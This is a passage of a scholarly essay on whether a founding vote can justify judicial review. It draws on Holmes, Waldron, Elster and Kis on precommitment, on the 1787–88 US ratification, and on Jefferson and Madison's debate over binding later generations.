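Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a nation that rests its laws on consent would commit itself to an agreement that it has deliberately made hard to change. His answer, as Kis summarises it, is that individuals cannot act together until they have settled on a way of making decisions. If the procedure is always open to challenge, the losers in every dispute can demand a different one, and the group never decides anything. Founders who make the basic procedures hard to change therefore give later citizens the means to act together. Holmes compares constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which restrain people but also make it possible for them to take part at all.

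Waldron replies that this is not precommitment. A committee that agrees to vote by show of hands makes what he calls a "procedural pre-decision", which settles how it will decide without trying to rule out any particular decision. Ulysses, by contrast, bound himself to make one particular act impossible.

He is right that the two differ, which limits what Holmes's argument can support. A people needs some settled procedure, but a legislature with the last word would provide one just as well as a court. Rothwell notes that some critics of review agree that even strict majority rule depends on prior arrangements, but deny that those arrangements have to include a bill of rights that judges enforce.

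Holmes later used the same insight against the Ulysses comparison. Holmes (2012) writes in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* that majority rule is "presupposed by, not produced by, collective choice". Ulysses was already a captain with an obedient crew when he gave his order. A scattered population with no agreed way of deciding, and no clear line between members and outsiders, cannot give itself orders as he did. Small political elites can, and they may have selfish reasons to do so. A government that binds itself to repay its debts, for instance, can borrow at lower interest.

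This is awkward for anyone who relies on a founding referendum. The 60 percent in the imagined republic could speak for the people only because someone had already decided who could vote and that a simple majority would be enough. Those rules may have been reasonable, but the referendum did not authorise them. The woman who could not vote lost her say at that earlier stage, so she can dispute the claim that "the people" chose the court, whatever the vote count.

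### A change of mind and an open instruction

Waldron rejects the comparison between constitutional rights and the mast even for a people that is already organised. He answers the worry about panic by arguing that panics are brief, so a delay would deal with them. The rules could require a legislature to pass certain bills twice, six months apart, and still leave the final decision to the majority. He also thinks constitution-makers are presumptuous to assume that later majorities will use their power to crush minorities.

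His main objection is that Ulysses is one man who knows, before and after the song, that swimming to the sirens would be a mistake. Citizens disagree about rights when they adopt a constitution, and they keep disagreeing even when they are calm. Suppose that most people in the republic opposed a racial hatred law at the founding and most support one thirty years later. Some have changed their minds, and others have died and been replaced by people with different opinions. There is no reason to treat the first majority's view as the people's considered judgment and the second's as a lapse of reason. Five judges who disagree with the legislature do not represent the people's considered judgment either.

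Freeman writes, in a line that Rothwell quotes, that precommitment prevents citizens from "later changing their minds" and deviating from their commitment to a just constitution. This leaves him open to objection, because people can change their minds for good reasons. Freeman could answer that abandoning a just constitution is wrong however calmly people do it. That may be so, but then his argument depends on what justice requires, which is what the citizens who disagree about the speech law disagree about.

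Waldron's other objection is that the people's orders to judges are unclear. The review essay *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002) illustrates the model with a drinker who arrives at a party and gives a friend her car keys, with strict instructions not to return them. Those instructions are clear, but suppose she had instead said, "Don't let me do anything unreasonable tonight." If the friend then stopped her from arguing with the host, he would be acting on his own view of what is reasonable. She might have been wise to trust him, but she would not have made that decision in advance. Judges who apply the words "freedom of speech" to a racial hatred law are in the same position as the friend in this second case, because they have to decide what the commitment is before they can enforce it.

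The Yes voter at least gave the open instruction, so part of his complaint is against himself. The No voter gave no instruction, so telling her that review is an exercise of her autonomy is like telling a passenger the same thing after the others have tied her to the mast.

Rothwell recounts that Waldron wrote that anyone who thinks constitutional precommitment resembles the story of Ulysses "is an idiot". Waluchow replied in *Constitutions as Living Trees: An Idiot Defends*.

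### Elster gives up the comparison

Elster applied the model to politics only tentatively. In 1979 he suggested that regular elections could be seen as "the electorate's method of binding itself" against its own impulsiveness. He withdrew the suggestion in *Ulysses Unbound*: "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." He had inferred a purpose from an effect. Fixed terms may protect voters from their passing moods even though no voters ever adopted them for that reason. Similarly, calling the result of a constitutional referendum self-binding would require evidence that the voters meant to restrain themselves, and many of them may have meant to restrain others.

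That possibility was one of two general doubts that made Elster retreat. His friend, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, had taught him to suspect that people in politics try to bind only others. Society, Elster wrote, has "neither an ego nor an id". An individual has a part that plans for the long term and can claim to speak for the whole person, but no group within a society has that standing. Elster (2009) returned to the problem in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, where he asks whether a legislature that writes a constitution is binding itself or binding others to give itself more freedom of action.

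One answer is that the community is a single agent with a life of its own. Ronald Dworkin argued that a genuine member of a political community shares in its acts even if she voted against them, much as a player shares in her team's defeat whatever she contributed. Waldron thinks this strains the idea of a self once the community extends over generations. Dworkin's argument also doesn't answer the No voter's question. She may well think of the constitution as something *her* country did, and feel proud or ashamed of it, but still ask why her judgment about the speech law counts for so much less there than a judge's.

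Elster also doubted whether constitutions bind at all, since a constitution has force only as long as officials and citizens treat it as binding, whereas the rope holds Ulysses whatever he thinks of it. If he is right, the equal-respect objection is less urgent, because the court has less power over citizens than it seems to. But review would then do less for the people it is supposed to protect. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* makes this reply to the related claim that courts rarely depart far from public opinion.

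Rothwell thinks that Elster retreated for the wrong reason. She argues that people can have commitments they never chose, so a constitution can commit citizens who had no part in making it. She openly says that constitutional precommitment is undemocratic and is meant to be. Her account may explain why an inherited constitution binds people, but it cannot support the ratification argument, which depends on the commitment being theirs *because* they chose it.

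### Would the same objections condemn elected legislatures?

Kis wanted to defend international human rights courts and thought he had to defend national ones first. He accepts both differences Waldron sees between Ulysses and a people. He also accepts Waldron's generous assumption that citizens care about justice and the common good, provided it also covers officials. But he denies that self-binding requires a lapse of reason or exact orders.

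He begins by applying the objections to parliaments. A few hundred legislators are a tiny fraction of citizens, and a majority of them may support a law that most citizens oppose. They also don't take binding instructions from voters, because they are supposed to act on their own convictions. If disagreement and independent judgment rule out self-government, then government by parliament is not self-government. Rousseau accepted that conclusion and held that a people which obeys laws made by representatives has enslaved itself, but Waldron regards representative democracy as a form of self-government.

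The parallel shows that Waldron cannot object to independent judgment as such. It does not follow that courts and legislatures must be either both legitimate or both illegitimate. Waldron does not need to claim that citizens precommit themselves to their legislators' decisions, because he defends legislatures on the ground that citizens choose them by equal votes and can replace them at the next election. Kis gives nearly the same answer to Rousseau when he argues that legislators may follow their own convictions because they remain accountable to the citizens. Judges are not accountable in that way, so Kis has to find something else that entitles them to follow their own convictions. He also has to show why anyone should want such judges.

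### Reliability without a spell

Kis wants them because one procedure can be more likely than another to reach correct decisions even if everyone involved is rational. He shows this first by comparing a legislature with direct popular votes. Condorcet's jury theorem, on which a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, assumes that each voter's chance of being right stays the same. Kis thinks this chance falls as the electorate grows, so the theorem may not favour the largest possible electorate.

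Learning about a complicated law takes time, and it improves the outcome only if it leads the voter to the right answer and her vote decides the result. Suppose that each of a million other voters is equally likely to vote either way. The chance that they split evenly, so that her vote decides, is about 1 in 1,250. If each is 51 percent likely to vote Yes, the chance of a tie is practically zero. For a legislator with 500 colleagues, the chances in the same two cases are about 1 in 28 and 1 in 31. Real votes do not work like coin tosses, but the difference in odds shows why it can be sensible for a citizen to stay fairly ignorant and for a legislator to study the bill.

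Kis expects ignorance to do harm because many of the errors it causes point the same way and so don't cancel out. Taxpayers who do not see all the taxes they pay will tend to underestimate what public services cost. He argues that the same problem can arise with moral questions, because people have to understand the lives of others who are socially distant from them. Someone who knows no gay couples may, without any ill will, misjudge what is at stake in a marriage law. Legislators have paid time and expert staff, and they compete for the votes of groups they might otherwise overlook. A citizen can therefore prefer to leave legislation to them without thinking of herself as Ulysses under the spell.

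This part of the argument succeeds at least against the claim that precommitment presupposes irrationality, and it also answers Waldron's description of procedural choice as mere pre-decision. If two procedures were equally good, choosing between them would be like a simple society's choice to trace descent through the father or through the mother. But if one is more reliable, people who entrench it are trying to prevent the worse decisions the other would allow, even though they cannot list those decisions in advance.

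Kis next argues that a legislature subject to judicial review is more reliable than one without it, because accountability has a built-in defect. A party may know that an important group of voters is mistaken about someone's rights, yet defer to the mistake in good conscience in order to win, because it believes its rivals would do far more harm in office. Judges do not face re-election, so they have no such reason to defer. An individual can bring a case to them even if her group is politically weak, and they have to hear her argument in detail. Those who might suffer from a legislature's compromises are therefore entitled to this protection.

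Waldron objects to arguments of this type on the ground that people who disagree about rights also disagree about how to reason about them. Some trust those with a personal stake, others trust scholars, and others think scholars only confuse the matter. Giving power to whoever is most likely to find the right answer therefore begs the question.

Kis replies that one can judge a procedure without first agreeing on the answers. If a litigant pays the judge, for example, anyone can see that the trial is unreliable without knowing who is in the right. Estlund adds that Waldron cannot rule out every appeal to reliability just by claiming that everything is controversial to some degree. Waldron must claim that any view about rights or fairness is open to *reasonable* rejection. It is hard to believe that anyone could reasonably reject the view that careful discussion is a better guide to rights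 than tossing a coin.

Reliability is therefore a legitimate consideration, but it does not clearly favour courts. Kis admits that judges lack the advantages of accountability, including the incentive to listen to distant groups that he has just counted in favour of legislatures. Independence from voters removes a source of error but also a source of information. Kis calls the comparison ultimately an empirical question, to be tested over long periods in many countries.

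In the speech case, Kis's argument helps only if the legislators were giving in to voters they thought mistaken. If they sincerely believed that racial abuse silences its targets, the defect Kis describes played no part, yet the court could still void the law. Access to the courts is uneven here too. The man facing prison for racist speech can challenge the statute and have his argument heard at length. The people he abused had nothing to challenge because the law was already on their side, and government lawyers probably defended the statute.

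Kis also has to explain why a reliable procedure produces the people's *own* decision when many of them reject it. He answers that a community's decisions are authentically its own to the extent that it treats its members as equals. A dissenter who knows that the procedure is at least as reliable as any alternative has evidence that the others are trying in good faith to treat her as an equal. Natalie Stoljar has criticised Waluchow's related idea that judges can look past a community's moral opinions to its real moral commitments. She argues that this distinction serves Waluchow's purpose only if authenticity depends on the content of the views, which undermines his purely procedural account of self-government. Kis avoids that inconsistency because content is part of his definition of self-government. But on his account, citizens who disagree about whether the speech law treats people as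 equals will also disagree about which decision was authentically theirs.

### Overruling in place of orders

Citizens might have no control over even a reliable court. Kis takes this seriously, and he rejects the view that people govern themselves whenever their laws treat them well. He imagines a voting machine that occasionally, at random, counts every Yes as a No and every No as a Yes. A single vote almost never decides anything, so each citizen loses almost no influence. People would still be right to feel insulted, because the machine counts their votes without regard to what they meant those votes to do.

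Representative government can have a similar effect without any machine. A citizen votes for a party because it promises a certain law. After the election, its legislators honestly change their minds and vote the law down, so her vote has made the law less likely. She could not have prevented this with binding orders, since legislators have to be free to act on their judgment. But she and her fellow citizens can remove the legislators at the next election, and that prospect gives legislators a reason to listen in the meantime. This is what Kis means by replacing orders with control.

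Citizens cannot remove judges in this way, so for courts Kis relies on the power to overrule decisions. If opposition to a ruling is broad and lasts long enough, the legislature can amend the constitution. After the court strikes down the speech law, legislators might instead pass a narrower law that covers only direct incitement to violence, and see whether one of the five judges changes sides. If the court strikes that down too, the dispute may slowly build the coalition needed for an amendment. Kis thinks this control can be adequate even if reversals are rare, because courts rule only on existing laws, only when someone brings a case, and only on constitutional grounds.

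This control is open to people whom the referendum left out. The woman who once could not vote and the man born later can now support an amendment on the same terms as anyone else, as can the No voter. But Kis's reply also makes the referendum nearly irrelevant. On his account, review is compatible with self-government because of what citizens can do about the court now. If a foreign power had imposed the same court with the same rules for appointment and amendment, the court would be just as reliable and just as open to correction.

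How much citizens can do depends on the amendment rule. Kis wants amendment to be "quite difficult" but still possible for a broad and lasting coalition. Suppose an amendment needs two-thirds of the legislature, each citizen's vote has the same weight in choosing legislators, and the legislature divides as the citizens do. If 60 percent want to restore the speech law, the ruling stands. If everyone then changed sides, leaving 40 percent in favour, it would still stand. The amendment rule therefore favours the judges' decision, because each opponent of the amendment cancels out two supporters. A citizen who supports the speech law has some control over the court, but less than a citizen who is content with the judges' decision. Lowering the threshold to a simple majority would remove that inequality, but it would also let an ordinary majority reverse the judges, which is what the precommitment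 was supposed to prevent.

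## The United States, 1787–1788: who voted and what they approved

Chief Justice Marshall's defense of judicial review in *Marbury* relied on a choice the American people had made in 1787 and 1788, when the states ratified the Constitution. That ratification is still the best-known example of a people adopting a constitution. The ratification argument works in this case only if the people who voted could speak for those who didn't, and if they approved the power that judges later used.

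### How the states ratified

In February 1787, Congress endorsed a meeting of state delegates in Philadelphia solely to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that joined the thirteen states. The delegates met in secret and wrote a new constitution instead. Under the Articles, all thirteen state legislatures had to consent to any change, but the delegates proposed that approval by specially elected conventions in nine states be enough. Ackerman (1984), in *The Storrs Lectures*, finds no legal basis for this. He notes that James Madison conceded the point and argued that the people's approval would "blot out antecedent errors and irregularities".

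Outside Rhode Island, voters elected delegates, who then debated the text and voted on it. Several results were close. Massachusetts ratified by 187 votes to 168. According to the tally on concon.info, Virginia ratified by 89 to 79 and New York by 30 to 27. All three states would have rejected the Constitution if ten delegates in Massachusetts, six in Virginia and two in New York had changed sides.

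New York's voters had elected 46 opponents of the Constitution and only 19 supporters. By the time the convention voted in July 1788, ten other states had ratified, and enough opponents gave way for ratification to pass. They had good reason to reconsider, since the union would now go ahead without New York if they rejected the Constitution. But a convention dissolves once it has voted, so its delegates, unlike legislators, do not have to face the voters again after changing their minds.

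Rhode Island was the only state to hold a referendum on the Constitution, and in March 1788 its voters rejected it by 2,711 to 239. Many supporters boycotted the vote, so the figures exaggerate the opposition. A state convention ratified the Constitution by 34 to 32 in May 1790, after Rhode Island had spent six months as the only state outside the union.

Critics at the time complained that people had little chance to study the Constitution and none to alter it. Nyberg (2026), in *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes how supporters rushed it through in Pennsylvania. They presented it to the state assembly the morning after the Philadelphia convention ended. Eleven days later, opponents stayed away to deny the assembly a quorum, and a constable dragged two of them into the chamber so that the assembly could call a ratifying convention. One representative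 estimated that fewer than one in twenty Pennsylvanians had read the document. Members of the ratifying convention could only accept or reject it as a whole, and they approved it by 46 to 23.

Pennsylvania was probably an extreme case. Virginia's convention sat for more than three weeks and New York's for more than five. But the legal scholar Suzanna Sherry recounts in the American Constitution Society's *It Is a Constitution We Are Expounding* (2009) that five states sent proposed amendments with their ratifications. Many delegates who voted Yes evidently wanted to change the Constitution they were approving.

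### Who had a vote

Ten of the thirteen states still had property requirements for voting in 1790, according to *State Voting Qualifications, 1776-1855*. An essay on the History News Network reports that eight states lowered or dropped the property requirement for the ratification, and in New York every free adult male citizen could vote. Most white men could therefore take part, which is the basis for the claim in *Constitution, Ratification of* that "the people" adopted the Constitution.

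Most adults did not vote for delegates to the ratifying conventions. In *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913), the historian Charles Beard estimated that about three-quarters of adult men did not vote in these elections, either because the law barred them or because they were indifferent. He thought probably no more than one man in six voted for ratification. Since women were about half of all adults, that is at most about one adult in twelve. Later historians have doubted Beard's larger thesis, that the framers were protecting their own investments, but the turnout estimate does not depend on it.

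A man who could have voted but stayed at home has a weaker complaint than someone who was legally barred from voting. The law barred nearly all women, all enslaved people, and Native Americans. Colonial Williamsburg's *Who Voted in Early America* notes that some property-owning women and free people of colour could vote in this period but later lost that right.

Thurgood Marshall, the first Black justice of the Supreme Court, discussed these exclusions in a 1987 speech for the Constitution's bicentenary, which the American Constitution Society reprints. He said that the framers' phrase "We the People" did not cover the majority of America's citizens. He also described how Southern delegates agreed to give Congress broad power over commerce in return for letting the slave trade continue until at least 1808, and how the Constitution counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a free person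 when dividing House seats among the states. This gave more seats to the states that enslaved the most people.

In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court used this exclusion as a legal argument, holding that Black Americans had never belonged to the people who made the Constitution and so could not be citizens. It also struck down an Act of Congress that had banned slavery in part of the western territories. The judges did so in the name of a people that, by their own account, did not include Scott, who was suing for his freedom.

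For a woman enslaved in 1788, premise 2 of the ratification argument is false. At the time, her complaint was as strong against Congress as against the courts, because she had no vote for Congress either. An amendment in 1870 barred the states from denying the vote because of race, and another in 1920 did the same for sex. Congress began to enforce the first seriously in 1965. As more people voted, Congress gained a better claim to represent everyone, but the ratification could not, because nobody can add votes to the conventions of 1788.

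Marshall did not use these facts to argue against the courts. As a lawyer he had won *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated schools. He credited amendments, a civil war and social change for the country's present respect for rights. That is a good defence of what the Constitution has become, and it does not rely on the vote of 1788. It may also give the descendants of people excluded from that vote a reason to value the Court.

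### What the text gave the judges

The Constitution does not expressly allow a court to void an Act of Congress. Article III gives the federal courts "the judicial Power" over cases that arise under the Constitution. Article VI makes the Constitution the supreme law and binds state judges to it. These clauses can be read to imply the power, because a judge who must follow the Constitution seems unable to apply a statute that conflicts with it. Some ratifiers read them that way. At the Virginia convention, John Marshall, the future chief justice, told fellow delegates that judges would declare a law void if it went beyond the powers the Constitution listed for Congress.

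Alexander Hamilton gave the fullest argument for judicial review in Federalist 78, one of a series of essays that he, Madison and John Jay wrote to support ratification. He treated legislators as agents who hold limited authority from the people. An agent's act is void if it exceeds his authority, so a statute that conflicts with the Constitution is void too. Hamilton argued that legislators should not judge their own limits and that courts ordinarily interpret laws, so a judge who cannot reconcile a statute with the Constitution must follow the Constitution. He denied that this put judges above legislators. He said it assumed only that "the power of the people is superior to both".

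"Brutus", the pen name of a New York opponent of the Constitution, foresaw and feared the same power. Parliament could correct English judges, he argued, but no one would be able to correct American ones. He expected them to interpret the Constitution by its "spirit" as well as its letter, and described them as "independent of the people, of the legislature, and of every power under heaven". If legislators interpreted the Constitution and abused that power, the people could remove them at the next election. His case only partly overlaps with Waldron's, since he mainly feared that federal judges would enlarge federal power at the expense of the states, and he wanted a bill of rights. But his point about elections is close to the one Waldron makes when he compares judges with legislators.

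Hamilton's argument is persuasive when the people's instructions are clear. His examples were the bans on bills of attainder, which are statutes that punish particular people without trial, and on ex post facto laws, which punish acts that were legal when committed. When the instructions are unclear, the judge is also an agent who may exceed his authority, and Hamilton named nobody to check him. Hamilton replied that judges could just as easily impose their own wishes when reconciling two conflicting statutes. But a legislature that dislikes how a court has reconciled its statutes can pass a third one, and it cannot override a court's reading of the Constitution that way.

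Few voters can have supported the Constitution because of this essay. Hamilton published it at the end of May 1788, when eight of the nine states needed had already ratified and New Yorkers had elected their delegates. Brutus had published his warnings about judges in a New York newspaper between January and March.

### Rights that the conventions never ratified

The conventions approved a constitution without a bill of rights. Critics demanded amendments during the ratification debates, and in 1789 Madison took the first ones through Congress, including the guarantees of free speech and religion. The Constitution lets Congress decide whether state legislatures or state conventions will ratify an amendment, and Congress chose the legislatures. By December 1791, enough legislatures had ratified ten amendments to make them part of the Constitution. Massachusetts, Connecticut and Georgia did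 not ratify them until 1939.

No American voter chose a delegate to decide on the Bill of Rights. This is awkward for anyone who uses the conventions to defend review, because many of the rights that courts enforce against statutes were not in the text the conventions approved. A defender of review could rely on the state legislatures instead, but then she accepts that ordinary elected legislators can speak for the people about rights. Waldron makes the same claim in defense of the statutes that courts strike down. She can add that three-quarters of the states had to agree, which is evidence of wide support among politicians but does not show that citizens took part in any special way.

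A better procedure would not have removed the problem that Waldron thinks decisive. He writes that the abstract terms of a bill of rights are at most "popularly selected sites for disputes" about what rights people have. People who adopt a guarantee of religious freedom choose the words they will later argue over without settling which side will win, and they may not have chosen who decides.

The First Amendment forbids laws "prohibiting the free exercise" of religion. Waldron cites peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus that members of the Native American Church take as a sacrament, as one example of a disagreement about rights. Oregon prohibited the drug for everyone. Two church members lost their jobs at a drug rehabilitation clinic for taking it, and the state refused them unemployment benefits. They thought that banning their sacrament prohibited the exercise of their religion, while Oregon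 thought that a general drug law was not aimed at religion. In 1990 five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the amendment does not normally exempt believers from a neutral law that applies to everyone.

Many members of Congress disagreed, and in 1993 they passed a statute to restore the stronger protection that the Court had refused. The Senate vote was 97 to 3. Four years later the Court ruled, by 6 to 3, that Congress had no power to impose this standard on the states. Both sides accepted the words that the legislatures had ratified two centuries earlier, but those words did not settle their dispute. The voters in the imagined republic at least approved a text that gave the court the final say about its meaning. Americans approved no such text in 1788 or 1791, so Waldron's reply is even stronger for the United States, the best-known case, than for the imagined republic.

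### Ackerman's two tracks

Ackerman has the most developed argument for still treating the founding as a decision of the people. He divides American politics into constitutional politics, the rare moments when the public is engaged, and normal politics, the everyday bargaining among politicians. Critics of review complain that a court that voids a statute thwarts the representatives of the living people. Ackerman replies that this confuses the people with the few hundred politicians in Congress who stand in for them, and who have no authority in normal times to undo what the people decided when they were fully engaged. *Abstract Democracy* (Sandalow 1992), a review of one of Ackerman's later books, quotes his description of the Supreme Court's task as a "preservationist function", protecting the people's earlier decisions from erosion during normal politics.

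Applying the theory therefore requires a way to recognise constitutional politics. In his 1984 lectures, Ackerman gave three signs of it: leaders appeal to the common good, a mobilised mass of citizens assents, and the citizens give their assent through institutions outside the ordinary ones. In later work he added that the people must know they are approving a fundamental change.

The ratification did well on the last two of these four points. Voters sent delegates to special conventions for a single purpose, and a new form of government was obviously at stake. The ratification is much better evidence of a popular decision than some of Ackerman's later examples. He treats the congressional election of 1866 as a popular decision for the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects individual rights against the states. Sandalow points out that the southern states had no representatives in the Congress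 elected that year. President Andrew Johnson campaigned against the amendment's supporters without ever mentioning the amendment, and he lost many votes through his behaviour on his campaign tour.

Mobilisation is more doubtful. If Beard was right that a quarter of adult men voted for delegates, then roughly one adult in eight voted, a smaller share than in even a poorly attended congressional election today. Ackerman could answer that the men who voted read and argued about the Constitution far more intensely than voters usually do. The claim about the common good is harder to defend. Thurgood Marshall described a bargain in which the South kept the slave trade and New England's shippers got their commercial powers, which looks very much like the trading of interests that Ackerman assigns to normal politics.

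The margins are also a difficulty. Ackerman wants broad popular support, but Barnett (2014), in *We the People*, complains that Ackerman never specifies how large a majority the people need to speak. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether the 187 to 168 vote in Massachusetts was enough. The vote in Pennsylvania was two to one, but according to Nyberg, one of its delegates later admitted that he had avoided telling people at home about any objections to the Constitution.

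Even if 1788 passes Ackerman's test, judges still have to work out what the people decided, and Sandalow sees a dilemma here. If judges state the decision in the specific terms that people had in mind, it cannot account for the large changes in government that came later. If they state it abstractly enough to cover those changes, it no longer sets limits that one can meaningfully attribute to the people. The peyote case shows the second problem, because judges on both sides could say that they were preserving the founders' decision when it was stated as abstractly as "religious freedom".

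### Consent by some for all

Barnett also rejects the assumption, shared by Ackerman and many of his critics, that a large enough majority can speak for the people. In a group of three, he argues, two members cannot consent on behalf of the third unless she has already made them her agents. The same applies to a supermajority, because it is still only part of the people. On this view, citing the majority that approved a constitution does not justify the constitution's authority over those who voted against it or did not vote, because the majority's right to decide for them itself needs justifying.

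Barnett's own solution treats each person as sovereign, an idea he finds in opinions by two Supreme Court justices in *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793). Since no government has asked everyone for consent, it may claim only the powers that everyone could be presumed to consent to. Barnett thinks nobody can be presumed to have given up her fundamental rights. A constitution is therefore legitimate if its procedures give good assurance that laws will respect those rights. Strong review might be one such procedure. But like the argument about what free and equal citizens would choose, Barnett's argument makes the actual vote almost irrelevant and leaves people disagreeing about which rights they have kept.

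Barnett's objection most weakens the comparison with arbitration, because the 168 delegates who voted No in Massachusetts never agreed to the arbitrator. A defender of the ratification could stop claiming that they consented and say only that they lost a fair vote. But then a majority in a later legislature has the same kind of authority, and a much wider electorate chose that legislature than chose the convention's delegates.

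Nyberg holds that a constitution can have democratic legitimacy without unanimous consent, provided that an inclusive and deliberative process created it and the people can still remake it. If the founding fell short, the constitution can still be legitimate if the people can remake it now. He argues that the ratification was too exclusionary and hasty to meet the first standard, and that the amendment rules are too restrictive to meet the second.

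The ratification argument succeeds only if the vote can justify the constitution to people who had no part in it. The founders may be less to blame if no eighteenth-century founding could have included everyone, but that does not provide the justification. Under Nyberg's alternative, people whom the founders excluded, or whose ancestors they excluded, would gain more than the vote gave them, because they could join in remaking the constitution on equal terms. But if they could do that, the constitution would be legitimate by his standard even if nobody had ratified it in 1788.

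## Jefferson, Madison and the state convention votes: binding later generations

Nobody who voted for a ratifying delegate in 1788 is still alive, so every American is now in the position of the man born after the imagined republic's referendum. Premise 4 of the ratification argument is that other people's approval still counts for him. Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, argued against this premise in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, six months after the Constitution took effect. The French Revolution had just begun, and Madison was taking the Bill of Rights through Congress.

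### Nineteen years

Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a right to use property and enjoy what it produces without owning it. A man who holds land on those terms cannot leave his debts attached to it, because he could then spend the income of several generations to come. Jefferson thought a society has only the combined rights of its members, so a generation cannot leave its debts to its successors either.

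To find out how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson first imagined that everyone was born on the same day, came of age at 21 and died at 55. At 21 these people could take on a debt for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he looked for the date by which most of the adults who made a commitment would have died. He took a table of 23,994 deaths from the French naturalist Buffon and supposed a society in which that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. It would always contain 348,417 people over 21. Half of those alive on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later. Jefferson rounded this up to 19 years.

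A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. If adults' ages were spread evenly from 21 to 55 and everyone died at 55, half of them would be dead after 17 years. Buffon's table gives a slightly longer term because some people live well past 55. If people came of age at 18 and all died at 80, a fair approximation for a rich country today, the term would be 31 years.

Jefferson mainly wanted to limit public debt, but he thought the same reasoning ruled out a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law. He held that each expires after 19 years and that enforcing it longer is "an act of force, and not of right". By that count the US Constitution lapsed in 1807, during Jefferson's second term as president. The imagined republic held its referendum thirty years ago, so on the modern figure of about 31 years its constitution would have about a year left.

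The cut-off is more arbitrary than the arithmetic makes it look. Jefferson counted the deaths of all adults, but only 60 percent of the republic's voters approved the constitution. If everyone voted and opinion did not vary with age, the surviving Yes voters would stop being a majority of the electorate after about ten years, not 31. Later citizens would also have a say only every 31 years, so someone who came of age just after one vote would be 49 at the next. Because Jefferson applied the rule to ordinary laws as well, the speech law would expire on the same schedule as the court's power to void it.

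Jefferson expected the reply that the living are already free because they can repeal whatever they dislike. He answered that the power of repeal "is not an equivalent". It might be one if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. But the people cannot call themselves together, their representation is unequal, and public councils are taken over by factions and corrupted by bribes. Opponents of a law that lapses face none of these obstacles. Jefferson's point covered even laws that a bare majority of legislators could repeal, so it applies with more force to a constitution that takes a two-thirds vote to amend.

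### Madison's reply

Madison argued the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that Jefferson's principle was wrong in theory for some public debts. He wrote that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state, and the dead have improved it. Those who enjoy the improvements owe something for them, and they meet that obligation by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to them. For example, a debt incurred to repel an invasion benefits people not yet born. Madison's one condition was that the living should not owe more than they received.

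Madison did not apply this argument to constitutions. Applied to them, it would suggest that the man born later may well owe some support to the free press and working courts that other people built and he grew up with. But a debt has an amount, which he can compare with what he received, whereas the judges' power to decide what free speech means has no such limit. He could also accept an inherited obligation as a reason to obey the court and still complain that his judgment does not count equally.

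Madison conceded that Jefferson might be right about constitutions in theory, but he raised practical objections. A government revised so often would lose the reverence that comes with age. Regular revision might create factions that would not otherwise exist, and if the country missed the renewal date, it might have no government at all. He also feared that expiring laws would lower the value of property as each deadline approached, to the advantage of the shrewdest buyers.

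Madison also conceded that a power to repeal is a weaker safeguard against oppression than a chance to reject, because laws are hard to pass. But the same obstacles would face anyone trying to renew a law before it lapsed. Deadlock in a legislature favours whatever happens by default, so an old law survives under Madison's arrangement even if most people want to be rid of it, and disappears under Jefferson's even if most people want to keep it.

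Madison saw no escape from these difficulties except the doctrine of tacit assent, which holds that people accept an established constitution unless they positively dissent from it. He thought society could hardly exist without this doctrine. In his view, majority rule rests on an agreement that everyone had to join at the start, not on nature, and people born later never joined that agreement. If their silence did not count as assent, each of them would have to accept majority rule expressly on coming of age, or the whole society would have to re-enact every law unanimously.

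This argument is convincing about majority rule in general. Some rule has to bind people who never accepted it, because new citizens are always being born. But, like Holmes's argument for settled procedures, it gives no reason to prefer a court to a legislature. Even by Madison's own test, it is hard to say that the man born later assents, since he is campaigning to remove the speech law from the judges' control. Madison could answer that the man accepts the amendment procedure by using it. But the man has no other lawful way to change the constitution, so using the procedure does not show that he thinks it fair.

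Wurman (2015), in *The Original Understanding of Constitutional Legitimacy*, reads Madison's letter as a prudential argument that people may have good reason to keep a constitution even if its legitimacy is imperfect. This is probably the most defensible use of the letter. The argument does not depend on any claim about what people have consented to, so it cannot be used to defend premise 4.

### What silence can prove

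Another version of tacit consent concerns the people as a whole rather than each person. Grewal and Purdy (2018) trace it through several centuries of political thought in *The Original Theory of Constitutionalism*. Rousseau wrote that yesterday's law does not bind today, but that the sovereign confirms a law by not abolishing it when it could. Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, wrote that when people leave a law in place, "the non-repealing passes for consent". On this view, a citizen born later may dissent, but he is one among millions, and the others have kept the constitution by leaving it in place.

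The argument then depends on whether later generations could have amended the Constitution. Waldron objects that a failure to amend proves little when amendment takes more than a majority. Under Article V of the US Constitution, either two-thirds of both houses of Congress or a convention called at the request of two-thirds of the state legislatures must propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states, now 38 out of 50, must ratify it. Thirteen states can therefore block a change that the other 37 want, and the thirteen smallest contain less than 5 percent of the population.

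If a simple majority of citizens could easily amend a constitution and never did, it would be reasonable to infer that no majority wanted to. With a two-thirds threshold, 66 percent could want a change and still not get it. Under Article V, more than 90 percent could want one and not get it, if their opponents lived in the right states. That case is extreme, but it shows how little can be inferred from the fact that Americans have not amended their constitution.

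The default rule can also create the appearance of consent. Suppose that 55 percent of the republic's citizens now want their court to keep the final say on rights, and that ending this power takes a two-thirds vote. The power survives, and its defenders say that the people have tacitly renewed it. If the founders had instead written that the power would lapse after thirty years unless two-thirds voted to extend it, it would have lapsed with public opinion unchanged, and its critics could say that the people had tacitly rejected it. The same is true for any level of support between one-third and two-thirds. Within that range, the outcome depends on the default the founders chose, so we cannot infer from it which side has more support today.

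A defender cannot justify the high threshold by saying that it was part of what the founders approved. That reply assumes their approval still counts for later citizens, which tacit consent was supposed to establish.

### The sleeping sovereign

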